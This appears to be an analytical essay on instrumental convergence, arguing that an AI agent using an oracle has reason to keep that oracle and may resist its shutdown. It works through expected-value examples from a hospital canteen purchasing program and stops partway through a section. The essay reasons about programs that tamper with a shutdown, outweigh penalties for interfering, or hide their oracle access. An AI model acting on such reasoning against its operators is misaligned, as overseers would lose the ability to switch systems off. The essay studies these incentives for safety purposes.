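# Why an agent that uses an oracle would try to keep it, and whether an oracle that erases itself prevents this

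## Oracles, the agents that use them, and whose self-interest is in question

In the AI safety literature, an oracle is an AI system that can affect the world only through its answers to questions. The oracle user, which may be a person, an organisation or another program, asks the questions and acts on the answers. Researchers and forum writers have debated oracles since at least 2008 as a way to get useful work out of a very capable AI without letting it act on the world directly. Most of that debate concerns what the oracle itself might do, but the user raises a separate problem. An agent that does better with an oracle's help seems to have a reason to keep the oracle available, almost whatever the agent's goal, and that reason can bring it into conflict with anyone who wants to switch the oracle off. One proposed remedy is an oracle that erases itself after a single answer.

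### The case for a machine that only answers

LessWrong's *Oracle AI*, an encyclopedia entry on the forum, credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. EA Forum's *Oracle AI* makes the same claim but qualifies it with "apparently". The idea was in circulation by August 2008, when the AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky complained in *Dreams of Friendliness* that people kept reinventing it. A comment under his post ties the concept to Bostrom. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines an oracle as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions, and concludes that such a system might be safer than an unrestricted AI but remains potentially dangerous.

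A shorter companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, spells out the obvious argument for oracles, which is that a machine with no manipulators cannot physically build its way out of a box. That leaves persuasion as its main way out, but persuasion may be enough. The paper recounts role-playing experiments in which Yudkowsky, playing a boxed AI, persuaded his human gatekeeper to release him in three out of five attempts.

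The same paper also argues that a safe oracle should be far easier to specify than a safe autonomous AI. Libertarians, communists and Kantians would each want an autonomous AI to have different values before calling it safe, but they would all describe a safe oracle as a system that stays in its box and answers accurately. That description is also much shorter than a description of a whole value system, though the paper warns against taking this comparison too literally. Yudkowsky would not accept that the oracle's description is short. "Have no effect on the world except through answers" sounds simple in English, but a spinning hard drive exerts a gravitational pull on everything around it, and nothing in physics distinguishes the effects that matter from the ones that don't.

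In *In defense of Oracle ("Tool") AI research*, Steven Byrnes argued that limits on oracles are easier to enforce. An outside auditor has at least a chance of checking a rule that the most capable AIs may only display output on a screen. It is harder to judge whether an AI that takes actions has a low enough impact. Byrnes added a note in 2022 that the post contains errors and no longer reflects his thinking, so it is best read for this one good point about enforcing rules.

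The current form of the proposal is Scientist AI, which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues put forward in 2025. It combines a world model that generates theories with an inference engine that answers questions and states its uncertainty. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes the underlying bet that if growing capability goes into explanation rather than open-ended agency, people have less reason to fear the deception and power-seeking they expect from agents.

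These arguments all concern keeping the oracle itself harmless. But an answer has an effect only when somebody acts on it, and people consult an oracle because they want the answer to change what they do, as *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) observes. Access to an oracle is therefore valuable. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) treats it as a potentially powerful resource and considers that alone a cause for concern. The user doesn't have to be human, either. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points to economic pressure to reduce human oversight, and as a result the questions will increasingly come from programs.

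### Goals, and how a program weighs them

Suppose a company that runs hospital canteens uses a purchasing program whose task is to spend as little as possible on food over the year. Before placing each weekly order, the program queries an oracle, for instance about whether a certain supplier will deliver on time.

The program's final goal, which it pursues for its own sake, is low spending over the year. Finding out which lorries will be late is an instrumental goal because the program pursues it only to keep spending low. If late lorries stopped affecting spending, the program would have no reason to find out about them.

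A standard way to model such a program is to say that it maximises expected utility. Utility is a number that measures how well an outcome serves the final goal; here, pounds saved against the budget will do. The expected utility of an option *a* is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes *s*, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s* | *a*) × U(*s*)

Suppose a local supplier is certain to deliver this week, which would save the company £400. A distant supplier would save it £1,000 if the lorry arrives on time, but if the lorry is late, the kitchens must buy at shop prices and the company loses £200. The program has not yet asked the oracle and puts the chance of an on-time delivery at 60%. The distant supplier's expected utility is 0.6 × 1,000 + 0.4 × (−200) = 520, which is more than 400, so the program orders from the distant supplier.

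The same arithmetic can apply to options other than suppliers. Suppose the IT department announces that the oracle will go offline on Friday, and the program can reply. "Object" and "say nothing" are then two more options, and the program scores them as it scores lorries, by the spending it expects to follow from each. "Object" can score better even if the program has no attachment to the oracle.

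*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives the general form of this reasoning. Its instrumental convergence thesis holds that some instrumental goals would make success more likely for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom's first example is self-preservation. An agent whose goal extends into the future can, in many scenarios, help achieve it by continuing to exist, so it has a reason to survive even if it does not value survival for its own sake. This example concerns the agent's own existence, so applying the thesis to a separate system that the agent relies on requires a further argument.

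Words such as "want" and "wish" can mislead here. Bostrom objects to speaking of an AI's "drives" because the word suggests an inner urge that willpower might resist. He points out that most adults file tax returns to avoid trouble, not because they have a drive to file. Similarly, a program "wishes" to keep its oracle, in the sense that matters for this argument, if keeping it scores higher than the alternatives.

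Whether an agent has reason to keep its oracle depends greatly on how far into the future its reward extends. An episodic reward depends only on the current question. If the company's engineers grade each order on that week's savings alone, and the program pursues only that grade, then it has no reason this week to keep the oracle for next week. It doesn't meet Bostrom's condition of having a goal that extends into the future. Engineers should be careful about relying on this, because a trained system may end up pursuing something else that was merely correlated with the reward in training.

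### Three wishes that are easy to run together

Friday comes and the oracle is still running. Somebody or something got the shutdown cancelled, and there are three candidates.

The oracle itself may have had a reason to keep running, and may have slanted an answer to that end. This requires the oracle to have a goal that its continued running would serve, and people have long disagreed about whether an oracle must have goals. Yudkowsky holds that it must, because it has to decide how to think, what information to gather and which of countless possible replies to give. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 15*, a summary of part of Bostrom's 2014 book, says an oracle could be either a tool without goals or a rational agent whose only permitted act is to answer. A pocket calculator counts as a narrow oracle of the first kind. Scientist AI is an attempt to build a very capable oracle that still has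 no goals. *From AGI to ASI* doubts that this removes the danger, because even a system that aims only to keep its prediction errors small gains by making the world, and its users' questions, more predictable.

The second candidate is the purchasing program. It has a reason to keep its access to the oracle as long as the oracle gives good answers. It would have the same reason to protect a weather service, or a calculator if it could not do sums. So if Bengio and colleagues succeeded in building an oracle that had no goals of its own, the program's reason would remain. It might even become stronger, because an honest oracle is more useful to the program than a scheming one.

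The people in charge may also come to depend on the oracle. The canteen company may have laid off its buyers when the oracle arrived, and a manager who reads Friday's notice may decide that the company cannot manage without the oracle. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* warns that a whole society could face this problem if an oracle became so important to the economy that "we dare not turn it off, whatever it does". This dependence comes from people and budgets, and it would arise even if neither the oracle nor the purchasing program had any goals.

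The three cases can look alike from the outside, since each ends with an oracle that outlives its shutdown date, but they call for different remedies. Engineers can address the first wish by making the oracle indifferent to its own survival, but this doesn't change the program's wish to keep the oracle. Even if a manager keeps enough human buyers for the company to survive a shutdown, the program may still resist it. When a person questions an oracle directly, the second and third wishes belong to the same person and are hard to distinguish. The canteen case is useful because a program asks the questions, which separates the two wishes.

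### Where the planning happens

Whether a user can act on a reason to keep its oracle depends on which part of the system makes plans. In the canteen example, the program does. It lists its options, requests a forecast, weighs the result and chooses. The oracle supplies a probability and may have no information about the budget. *AI Safety* (2026) describes a way of deploying Scientist AI that follows the same pattern. A separate agentic system proposes an action, such as installing a software patch, and a predictor without goals estimates its consequences. Explicit safety criteria then determine whether the action goes ahead, waits for human approval or is replaced by a safer fallback. Unlike the canteen program's oracle, which only helps the program, this predictor serves as a check on the agent, so the agent might have reason to get rid of it as well as reason to keep it.

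In the second arrangement, the user hands the planning over to the oracle. *Decomposing Agency*, a 2024 forum post by owencb, describes this arrangement. It breaks agency into four components: goals, the capacity to act, awareness of one's situation, and the capacity to plan. People usually have all four, but separate systems can supply them. What the post calls a "planning oracle" provides the planning and the awareness of the situation. The user, a "passive actor", provides the goal and carries out the plan. A patient who goes to a doctor for tests and then follows the prescription at home is using the doctor this way. A listed company, a legal entity with a goal (shareholder value) and no mind, uses its board the same way, to work out what it should do.

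A passive canteen program would ask its oracle "What should I order?" and order it. The program cannot scheme to keep its oracle because it cannot scheme at all, but the oracle can scheme on its behalf without having any goal of its own. If the oracle is asked for the plan that keeps food spending lowest over the year, and losing the oracle would raise spending, the best plan may well include a step that prevents the loss. The oracle works out that step in service of the user's goal. An observer who found the step in the oracle's output could easily mistake it for the oracle's own wish to survive.

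*Decomposing Agency* allows for this sort of planning, which is useful towards a user's goals and has no goals of its own. It also warns that strong planning ability may be hard to build without introducing some ulterior motive. It lists as an open question how power-seeking and instrumental convergence extend to agents made of separable parts. A co-author remarked about a year later that the post raises many more questions than it answers, and this question is still open.

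In the third arrangement, a simple program feeds each answer into the next question. It sends the oracle the stock list and the budget and asks what to find out first. The oracle replies that the price of rice in March matters most. The program pastes that reply into a new question, gets another answer, and after twenty rounds places an order. Each answer is only text, so the oracle still fits its definition, but the loop as a whole gathers information, sets sub-goals and spends money. The planning happens across the sequence of calls rather than in any one component, and the program keeps the running record that connects them. A commenter on *Decomposing Agency* suggests that chaining an oracle to an actuator is one way people could build a harmful optimiser by accident. This is a conjecture, but such a loop takes very little code. Byrnes describes a slower loop in which people ask an oracle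 how to build a more powerful successor and then build it.

The arrangements also differ in how much the user depends on the oracle. Without its oracle, a program that plans for itself makes worse guesses but still places orders, whereas the passive actor and the loop stop working. These two depend on the oracle most and are least able to protect it themselves, so any defence of it has to come from its own answers. It may be hard to tell which arrangement is in use. In the formal model of *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (2026), a machine that queries an oracle receives only the response. The process behind the response may be a plain lookup or may pursue goals, and it may change from one call to the next.

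### Two questions about the user

The first question is whether the canteen program, or any oracle user, really has a reason to keep its oracle, and when that reason is strong enough to matter. The second is what erasure would change if it does. Erasure here means destroying the oracle for good, whereas a reset clears its memory and lets the questions continue. After erasure, the program has no oracle to defend, but its goal is still low spending, and good forecasts would still help it spend less. Its reason for keeping the oracle may therefore outlast the oracle. That reason would favour preventing the erasure beforehand and finding a substitute afterwards. Bostrom notes that software agents able to copy themselves may place little value on preserving any particular implementation, and the canteen program has even less reason to value one particular oracle if another would answer as well.

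## The argument that an oracle user will try to keep its oracle

The argument has five premises, and none of them depends on what the oracle user is trying to achieve.

1. The user has a final goal, and decisions that it has yet to make will affect how well it achieves that goal.
2. Better information improves those decisions.
3. The oracle supplies better information than the user would otherwise have.
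4. The user may lose access to the oracle.
5. The user can do something that makes the loss less likely.

If all five hold, the user has a reason to protect its access. Suppose access is worth *V* to the user, and some action would lower the probability of losing it by *d*. The action is then worth *d* × *V*, and taking it is better than doing nothing whenever the user would lose less than that by taking it.

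The canteen program could protect its access to the oracle honestly, by paying the licence fee early or sending the IT department an accurate estimate of what the shutdown would cost. It could also tamper with the shutdown. The premises give the program no reason to prefer the honest methods unless they require fewer resources or are more likely to work.

Nobody seems to have published this whole argument for oracle users, so it has to be assembled from parts. Decision theorists have proved a version of premise 2, and AI-safety writers have argued that agents with many different goals will protect whatever is generally useful to them. Connecting the two takes further steps, because the theorem is about whether an agent should look at an answer before it acts, not whether it should defend the source of the answers.

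### Good's theorem

The value of information is how much better an agent expects to do if it learns something before choosing. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that this value is never negative for an ideally rational agent if the information is free.

*Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) recounts the puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer that Good was answering. Suppose you are thinking of betting on a horse. You can work out its chances using only the fact that the champion jockey will ride it, or using that fact plus everything else you know about the race. Ayer was attacking the view that each probability is correct relative to its own evidence. If both are correct, Ayer asked, why should you bet according to the second? Good replied that you expect to win more by doing so. Frank Ramsey had reached a similar result in two unpublished manuscript pages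 in the 1920s, and L. J. Savage proved a form of it in 1954.

The proof is short. The user has to choose an option *a* without knowing the state of the world *s*, and the oracle will return some answer *e*. Let P(*s*, *e*) be the user's own probability that the state is *s* and the answer is *e*, and let U(*a*, *s*) be the utility of choosing *a* in state *s*. Now define

f(*a*, *e*) = Σₛ P(*s*, *e*) × U(*a*, *s*)

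This is the part of option *a*'s expected utility that comes from the cases in which the answer is *e*. A user that doesn't ask has to pick one option for all the cases together, so it expects

maxₐ Σₑ f(*a*, *e*)

A user that asks first can pick a different option for each answer, so it expects

Σₑ maxₐ f(*a*, *e*)

Let *a*\* be the option the user would pick without asking. Whatever the oracle answers, *a*\* is still available, so the best option given that answer scores at least as well as *a*\*. Adding this up over all the answers shows that the second quantity is at least as large as the first, which proves the theorem.

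Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* compares the oracle's possible answers to US states and the user's options to tax regimes. Suppose the federal government wants to maximise total net income and can either impose one regime on the whole country or give each state the regime that works best there. The tailored scheme does at least as well as the uniform one in every state, so it does at least as well overall.

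The two quantities are equal if *a*\* stays the best choice whatever the oracle answers. Otherwise, asking is strictly better. The canteen program's best choice of supplier depends on the answer. Without an oracle, it chooses the distant supplier, which has a 60% chance of saving £1,000 and a 40% chance of losing £200, for an expected saving of £520. The local supplier would save a certain £400.

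Suppose the oracle correctly predicts 90% of on-time deliveries and 90% of late ones. When it predicts an on-time delivery, the program orders from the distant supplier, and these cases contribute 0.54 × £1,000 − 0.04 × £200 = £532. When it predicts a late one, which happens 42% of the time, the program switches to the local supplier, and these cases contribute 0.42 × £400 = £168. The total is £700, so the forecast is worth £180 a week.

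An oracle that is right 55% of the time would be worth nothing here. Even after a warning of lateness, the distant supplier would have the higher expected saving, so the program would order from it anyway. At these prices, the oracle's forecasts have value only if they are right more than 60% of the time. Premise 3 therefore requires the oracle's answers to be good enough to change what the user does, not just to contain information the user lacks.

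### What the proof takes for granted

"Free" means without cost of any kind. Ahmed and Salow list money, time and lost opportunities as costs, and point out that Good isn't telling anyone to check a tax return with every accountant in town. If an answer does have a cost, the user asks for it only if the gain is greater than the cost.

Asking also must not change the situation the user is asking about. Brian Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. When Abbott asks whether he is sure it's dry, Costello says yes, because he lit it a little while ago to check. An oracle user could make the same mistake if, say, the distant supplier learned of the query and gave its lorries to a customer who seemed keener. The blog post *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* identifies the related assumption that the answer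 must not itself change how good an option is in a given state.

*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) gives a more technical list of conditions. One is that the user's choices do not alter the probabilities of the states. This condition often fails in games against other players, where extra information can leave an agent worse off. The list also includes consistent planning over time and well-behaved prior probabilities.

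The user must also expect to handle the answer sensibly. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who believes his captor is about to put a worm in his brain that will make him believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows. The prisoner has no reason to want the experiment. Neither does a compulsive loser, who would understand the result and then pick the worst option. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) describes this condition as a Bayesian agent trusting a better-informed version of itself. The canteen program might lack that trust if it expected its engineers to replace its decision rule before the next order.

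Ahmed and Salow have a stranger counterexample, in which the user can't tell exactly what it has learned. An unmarked clock has a single hand that can point in any of 60 directions, and you can read its position at a glance only to within one step. If it points at 53, you learn that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those numbers are even, so "even" looks likely when the truth is odd, and the reverse happens when the truth is even. Suppose you can bet on odd or even, and each bet costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if it wins. You would buy the losing bet after every glance, so you would do better not to look. This is a problem for the claim that Good's theorem is a platitude, but it matters less for oracles, because an oracle's answer is usually a piece of text and a program can tell which text it received.

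The theorem also depends on how the agent evaluates its options. Good's proof uses Savage's decision theory and fails in evidential decision theory, where an agent judges an option partly by what choosing it would be evidence of. Skyrms describes a variant of Newcomb's problem in which a reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if she expects you to take that box alone and leave a visible $1,000 behind. She then offers to let you look inside before you choose. An evidential reasoner will probably refuse, because it foresees that after looking it will take both the box and the $1,000, which would be evidence that the box is empty. Most oracle queries are very different from this problem.

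Ahmed and Salow stress that a tip can mislead, and the theorem shows only that listening is the better choice in expectation. All the probabilities in the proof are the user's own, so a user that wrongly believes its oracle is excellent will try just as hard to keep it as a user that is right, and will protect it more than its quality justifies.

### What twenty future decisions are worth

Good's theorem concerns a single choice, but a reason to keep an oracle has to come from future choices. Suppose each decision has two options, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, and the user cannot tell which is which. Without an oracle, the user picks the right option half the time, so the expected value of each decision is 0.5. An oracle that is right 90% of the time raises this to 0.9.

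The proof gives the same figure. For each of the oracle's two possible answers, f is 0.45 for the option the oracle recommends and 0.05 for the other. Choosing after the answer gives 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.9, and choosing beforehand gives 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.5. Each answer is therefore worth 0.4, and over 20 future decisions the oracle is worth 8.

Adding up the gains assumes that the decisions are independent, so that a bad choice today doesn't spoil tomorrow's options. Janina Hosiasson, a logician from Warsaw, made such an argument in 1931, well before Good. As Torsell reconstructs it, she considered someone who chooses from the same list of gambles on many occasions, and showed that the sum of the expected gains is at least as large when the person has more information. *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (2026) proves that extra information still can't have negative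 expected value for an agent partway through a longer task, where decisions do affect each other. In that proof, each action's score includes what the agent can achieve afterwards, and the rest works much like Good's.

A single answer can also help with more than one decision, so 0.4 per decision may be too low for an oracle whose answers stay useful. For example, a forecast that the price of rice will rise in March is useful for both this week's order and next month's menu. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) studies this effect formally.

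Now suppose there is a 25% chance that somebody will switch the oracle off permanently before the first of the 20 decisions. The user expects a total of 18 with the oracle and 10 without it, so the risk lowers the expected total to 0.75 × 18 + 0.25 × 10 = 16. The user would therefore sacrifice up to 2 to remove the risk completely, which is as much as it gets from two decisions it is certain to get right.

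Partial protection is worth proportionally less, so an action that cuts the risk from 25% to 15% is worth 0.8. Protection is also worth less when fewer decisions remain. If the threat comes with only ten left, access is worth 4 and removing the risk is worth 1. After the last answer arrives, the user has no reason to protect the oracle.

The figure of 0.4 also assumes that the user has nothing else to consult. If the user could instead use a cheap forecasting service that is right 80% of the time, the oracle would add only 0.1 per decision. Access would then be worth 2 over 20 decisions, and the user would give up at most 0.5 to remove the 25% risk. The value of access depends on how much better the oracle is than the next best source, so even an extremely accurate oracle may not be worth defending.

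That gap can widen without any improvement in the oracle. Bostrom observes that an agent that can consult dependable experts may not need to know or work out much itself, and may prefer to have less knowledge and intelligence if they take resources to acquire and maintain. His example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. Suppose an oracle user is initially right 70% of the time unaided, and the oracle adds 0.2 per decision, so it is worth 4 over 20 decisions. If the user then stops maintaining its own forecasting and its unaided accuracy falls to 50%, the same oracle is worth 8. It was reasonable for the user to let its skills decline, but it now has twice as much reason to resist a shutdown.

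### Users that discount the future

Many tasks have no fixed number of decisions. The usual way to handle this is to discount, which means giving each later payoff less weight than the one before it. For the same two-option decisions, the value of continued access is then

*V* = (*q* − ½)γ/(1 − γ)

Here *q* is the probability that the oracle is right, which we take to be at least ½. Without the oracle, the user has a ½ chance of being right, so each answer raises that chance by *q* − ½. The discount factor γ (gamma) is at least 0 and less than 1. The user gives the next decision a weight of γ relative to the present one, the decision after that a weight of γ², and so on. These weights add up to γ/(1 − γ). The sum starts at γ rather than 1 because the user already has the answer to its present question, so only later answers depend on keeping the oracle.

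γ can also represent a chance that the task will end. If the canteen company might cancel the purchasing contract after any order, with probability 1 − γ each time, then γ/(1 − γ) is the expected number of orders still to come. A γ of 20/21, or about 0.952, makes this number exactly 20, and with *q* at 0.9 the oracle is again worth 8.

| γ | γ/(1 − γ) | Value of access when *q* = 0.9 | Most the user would pay to remove a 25% risk |
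|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 7.6 | 1.9 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 39.6 | 9.9 |

A user with a γ of 0 ignores the future, so under this argument it has no reason to protect its oracle. At the high-γ end of the table, γ matters much more than the oracle's accuracy. Replacing a 90% accurate oracle with a perfect one raises *V* by a quarter, whereas raising γ from 0.95 to 0.99 multiplies *V* by more than five. Engineers who want to know how hard a program might work to keep its oracle should therefore find out how far ahead the program plans before they consider how accurate the oracle is.

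The table considers a single threat. If the oracle instead has a probability *h* of disappearing before each future decision, the user replaces γ in the formula with γ(1 − *h*). With γ at 0.95 and *h* at 5%, *V* drops from 7.6 to about 3.7. Removing that 5% risk for good would be worth about 3.9 to the user, about twice as much as removing a one-off risk of 25%. A standing policy that lets operators switch the oracle off at any time could therefore give the user more reason to object than a single announced shutdown.

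### The place of oracles among general instrumental goals

The best-known arguments that AI agents will protect what they depend on barely cover oracles. Steve Omohundro argued in a 2008 paper, *The Basic AI Drives*, that most highly capable AI systems would have incentives to preserve themselves, keep their current goals and acquire resources. *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, quotes his reason for the last incentive, which is that all computation and physical action needs space, time, matter and free energy, and having more of them helps with almost any goal. An oracle isn't one of these four resources, although it needs all of them to run.

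Bostrom comes closer, arguing that better reasoning tends to help an agent achieve its goals and that, for similar reasons, agents will tend to value many kinds of information. He adds that information has no value if it will never affect any of the agent's decisions, as with the 55% oracle above. He also notes that the standard model assumes nobody else can see into the agent, which may not be true of a program whose operators can read its records. He does not go on to argue that an agent would protect the system that supplies its information.

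*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) turns the general argument into a mathematical model. An agent acts in a universe of separate regions. Its utility is the sum of how much it likes the final state of each region, and it may be indifferent to some regions. The actions it can take in a region depend on the resources it sends there, and some actions produce more resources than they use. The agent always follows the best strategy available.

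Their second theorem concerns a region that the agent is indifferent to. Every optimal strategy interferes with that region if the agent can extract resources from it without any lasting cost, and those resources would allow a better result elsewhere than the agent could achieve with no outside resources. Their third theorem extends this to an agent that cares a little about the region. The agent still interferes whenever the gain elsewhere is greater than Δu, the most that the state of the region can matter to it.

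The canteen program and the server room roughly fit this model. The program places no value on what happens in the server room for its own sake, but actions there determine whether it keeps its oracle. Benson-Tilsen and Soares define resources broadly enough to include technology, meaning machines and techniques for turning some resources into others, so access to an oracle might count as a resource. If it does, the third theorem shows that a mild preference for obedience can be too weak to stop the program from interfering with a shutdown. Suppose engineers make the program treat interfering as a loss of 1. In the 20-decision example, removing the 25% risk is worth 2, so the program interferes anyway. Later proposals for removing the incentive to keep the oracle have to do more than add a small penalty.

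Agents in the model also cooperate with others through trade, as long as they gain more from it than from taking things by force. A canteen program that can't get into the server room may do best by making a persuasive business case for keeping the oracle, which is reassuring only while the program has no better option.

The agent in this model has no use for an oracle's answers because it always finds the best strategy. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that this amounts to assuming that the agent is more or less omniscient. They suggest that a version for agents with limited reasoning might reveal further instrumental goals, including a wish for information about logical truths that are hard to compute. An oracle could supply that information, but their theorems don't cover this case.

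*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, by Alex Turner, Logan Smith, Rohin Shah, Andrew Critch and Prasad Tadepalli, proves that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options open. "Most" here means that if you take a reward function and consider every way of reassigning its rewards among the possible outcomes, the best policy keeps more options open in at least half of these cases. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Turner on the podcast AXRP, describes power in this work as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Turner gives an intuitive explanation in the interview, which is that an agent's abilities to do different things often go together. If the agent dies, it can do neither of two tasks, and if it becomes faster, it probably gets better at both.

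Losing an oracle closes off options, because a user with access can either ignore the answers and do anything it could do without them, or make its choices depend on them. But the theorems concern optimal behaviour in a Markov decision process, a model in which the agent sees the whole current state of its environment. Such an agent has much less to learn from an oracle than a real program does. The result also requires the environment to have the right symmetries, which someone would have to check for a particular user and shutdown procedure. In the interview, Turner doubts that maximising an objective describes people and their goals well.

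These general results support the oracle argument but do not prove it. They explain why agents with very different goals might protect the same thing, and Good's theorem explains why that thing could be a source of answers. Whether a particular user has reason to protect its oracle depends on the value of access, which in turn depends on details such as how accurate the oracle is, what the user could do without it and how many decisions are left.

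Arbital's entry warns against assuming that an agent will choose a strategy just because it is more useful than doing nothing. You could get to San Francisco by buying a $20,000 plane ticket, but you won't if another seller charges $400. Likewise, in the 20-decision example, an oracle user won't spend 2 on stopping a shutdown if it can rent an equally good oracle for 1.

The entry also compares instrumental goals to a chess program's pawns. The program often defends its pawns, but it will sacrifice one whenever that makes checkmate more likely. Similarly, the canteen program would sell its oracle licence if the sale would save more than it expected to save from all the remaining forecasts.

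## When the argument is weak or fails

Each of the five premises is false in some ordinary situation. When one is false, the canteen program has less reason to keep its oracle, or none.

### Too little left to decide

The argument holds only if the agent using the oracle still has decisions to make. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or improving her own mind would only delay the milk. Sia might ask an oracle once which shop has milk, but spending time protecting the oracle after that would also delay her.

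*The Veto Variable* (2026) explains why other goals are different. If an agent must keep operating for some time to achieve its goal, a shutdown before then makes it less successful, simply because of what the goal is. The paper is about an agent's own shutdown. For an oracle, the relevant period is how long the user will keep asking questions, which may end long before the task does. In the 20-decision example, removing a 25% risk of shutdown was worth 2 to the user. With one decision left and its answer still to come, removing that risk is worth 0.1.

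A task that looks bounded may not be, because the agent can keep checking whether it has succeeded. Suppose Sia's goal is to make it as probable as possible that you have your milk. After handing over the bottle, she could still ask the oracle whether it contained milk, and then whether her memory of handing it over is accurate. Each check raises the probability slightly, and a strict maximiser will protect its oracle for that small gain if protecting it lowers the probability by less. Engineers who want a bounded task have to limit how certain the program tries to be, as well as what it has to do.

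Gallow also objects more generally to claims about what agents will do "whatever their goals". He supposes that Sia's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, including desires about the acts themselves. In a one-off choice, she is then equally likely to prefer either of any two acts, so she is as likely to prefer allowing a shutdown as blocking it. If she has three options, she has at least a 25% chance of choosing each one, including the most harmful. But over a series of decisions, Gallow finds a bias towards choices that leave her more choices later, which might favour keeping an oracle.

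This result only slightly weakens the argument about oracle users, because nobody picks their goals at random. A company connects a program to an oracle when it expects the answers to help with the program's task. But even a useful program can be an exception. For example, a program whose task is to retire old software, including the oracle, would have a reason to move Friday's shutdown earlier.

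### Answers that add nothing

An oracle can lose its value after a single answer. Suppose the same option is right in all 20 decisions, perhaps because one of two suppliers is better, and the user sees no results until the end. The user can ask once and apply the answer 20 times, so further access is worth nothing if the oracle is never wrong.

If the oracle is right 90% of the time, the value of asking the same question again depends on whether its mistakes are independent from one query to the next. If they are, the user can ask twice more and take the majority answer, which raises accuracy to 97.2% and gives an average of 1.44 more correct decisions over the 20. If the oracle repeats the same mistake every time, asking again adds nothing.

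A program also has no reason to defend its oracle if it can rent an equally good one, provided the rental would still be available after the oracle is lost. If a regulator bans all such oracles, the program's only alternative is to guess unaided. The same program might therefore accept the loss of one oracle but resist a general ban.

Bad answers are a less reliable exception, because an oracle that gives them can still be useful. If an oracle is right only 10% of the time about two options, a user who knows this can do the opposite and be right 90% of the time. A biased oracle is worse, because the user may not know about the bias. Suppose the local supplier has tampered with the canteen program's oracle so that it warns of a late lorry every week. The program still believes the oracle is 90% accurate, so it orders locally every week and saves £400 each time. Without an oracle, it would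 have ordered from the distant supplier and expected to save £520. The program therefore loses £120 a week by using the forecasts, but still values them at £180 a week.

The program ought to become suspicious after ten warnings in a row, because it expects a warning in 42% of weeks and the chance of such a run is less than 1 in 5,000. But it can't check the warnings against deliveries, because when it orders locally it never finds out whether the distant lorry would have been late. A supplier that limited itself to one or two extra warnings a month could probably go unnoticed for a long time.

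### When being informed is a disadvantage

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) lists information, resources and cognitive enhancement among the things that clearly increase an agent's power to achieve its goals. This is much less clear when the agent deals with others who can react to what it knows. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes that the usual instrumental goals have exceptions in game-theoretic settings like this. For example, an agent might want to change its own goals so that it always honours contracts, because others would then be more willing to deal with it. Others can also react to whether an agent has an oracle.

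Suppose the canteen company wants to sell a used freezer, and the program handles the sale. The compressor is equally likely to be sound or faulty, and neither side can tell which. A sound freezer is worth £800 to the company and £1,000 to the buyer. A faulty one is worth nothing to the company and £200 to the buyer, who can use the parts. On average, the freezer is worth £400 to the company and £600 to the buyer, and they agree on £500.

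Now suppose the program has an oracle that can identify a faulty compressor, and the buyer knows it. At £500, the program would sell only a faulty freezer, since it would rather keep a sound one worth £800. The buyer expects this and refuses to pay £500 for £200 worth of parts. At £800, the program would sell either kind, but the buyer would get a freezer worth only £600 on average. They can therefore agree only on the sale of a faulty freezer, at perhaps £100.

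| The program's position | Buyer's offer | Result if sound | Result if faulty | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No oracle | £500 | £500 | £500 | £500 |
| Oracle, and the buyer knows | £100 | £800 (keeps freezer) | £100 | £450 |
| Oracle, and the buyer doesn't know | £500 | £800 (keeps freezer) | £500 | £650 |

The company loses £50 if the buyer knows its program has an oracle. The program would pay up to £50 to give up its access for the day, if the buyer could verify that the access was gone. A mere promise not to use the oracle would be worthless, because a program with access would gain by breaking it. This does not contradict Good's theorem, because here the buyer's offer depends on whether the program is informed.

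This example should give overseers little comfort. A secret oracle is worth £150 more to the program than no oracle, so a market that penalises known access also rewards hiding it. The harm in one freezer sale also won't give the program reason to give up an oracle worth £180 every week, because the harm has to outweigh everything else the oracle is good for.

Gallow describes an agent that gives up resources to stay ignorant in a relative of Skyrms's Newcomb problem. The agent, Sia, reasons evidentially and wants only paperclips. A predictor that is never wrong has already given her 100 paperclips if it foresaw that she would later hand one back, and none otherwise. Before she decides whether to hand one back, she can give up 90 to avoid hearing the prediction. If she hears it, she will see no point in handing one back, so she should expect to end up with none. If she gives up the 90, she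 will hand one back and finish with 9.

So Sia pays, at least if she plans by predicting her own later choices. If she could commit to a plan at the start, she would keep the 90, hand back 1 and finish with 99. Information hurts her only because she can't commit. An oracle user that negotiates with parties able to inspect its program might face a similar problem.

### What a shutdown notice tells the user

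A user has no reason to protect its oracle if it faces no threat or can do nothing about the threat. If the canteen program can place orders but cannot reach the server room, the IT department or a manager, it cannot protect the oracle.

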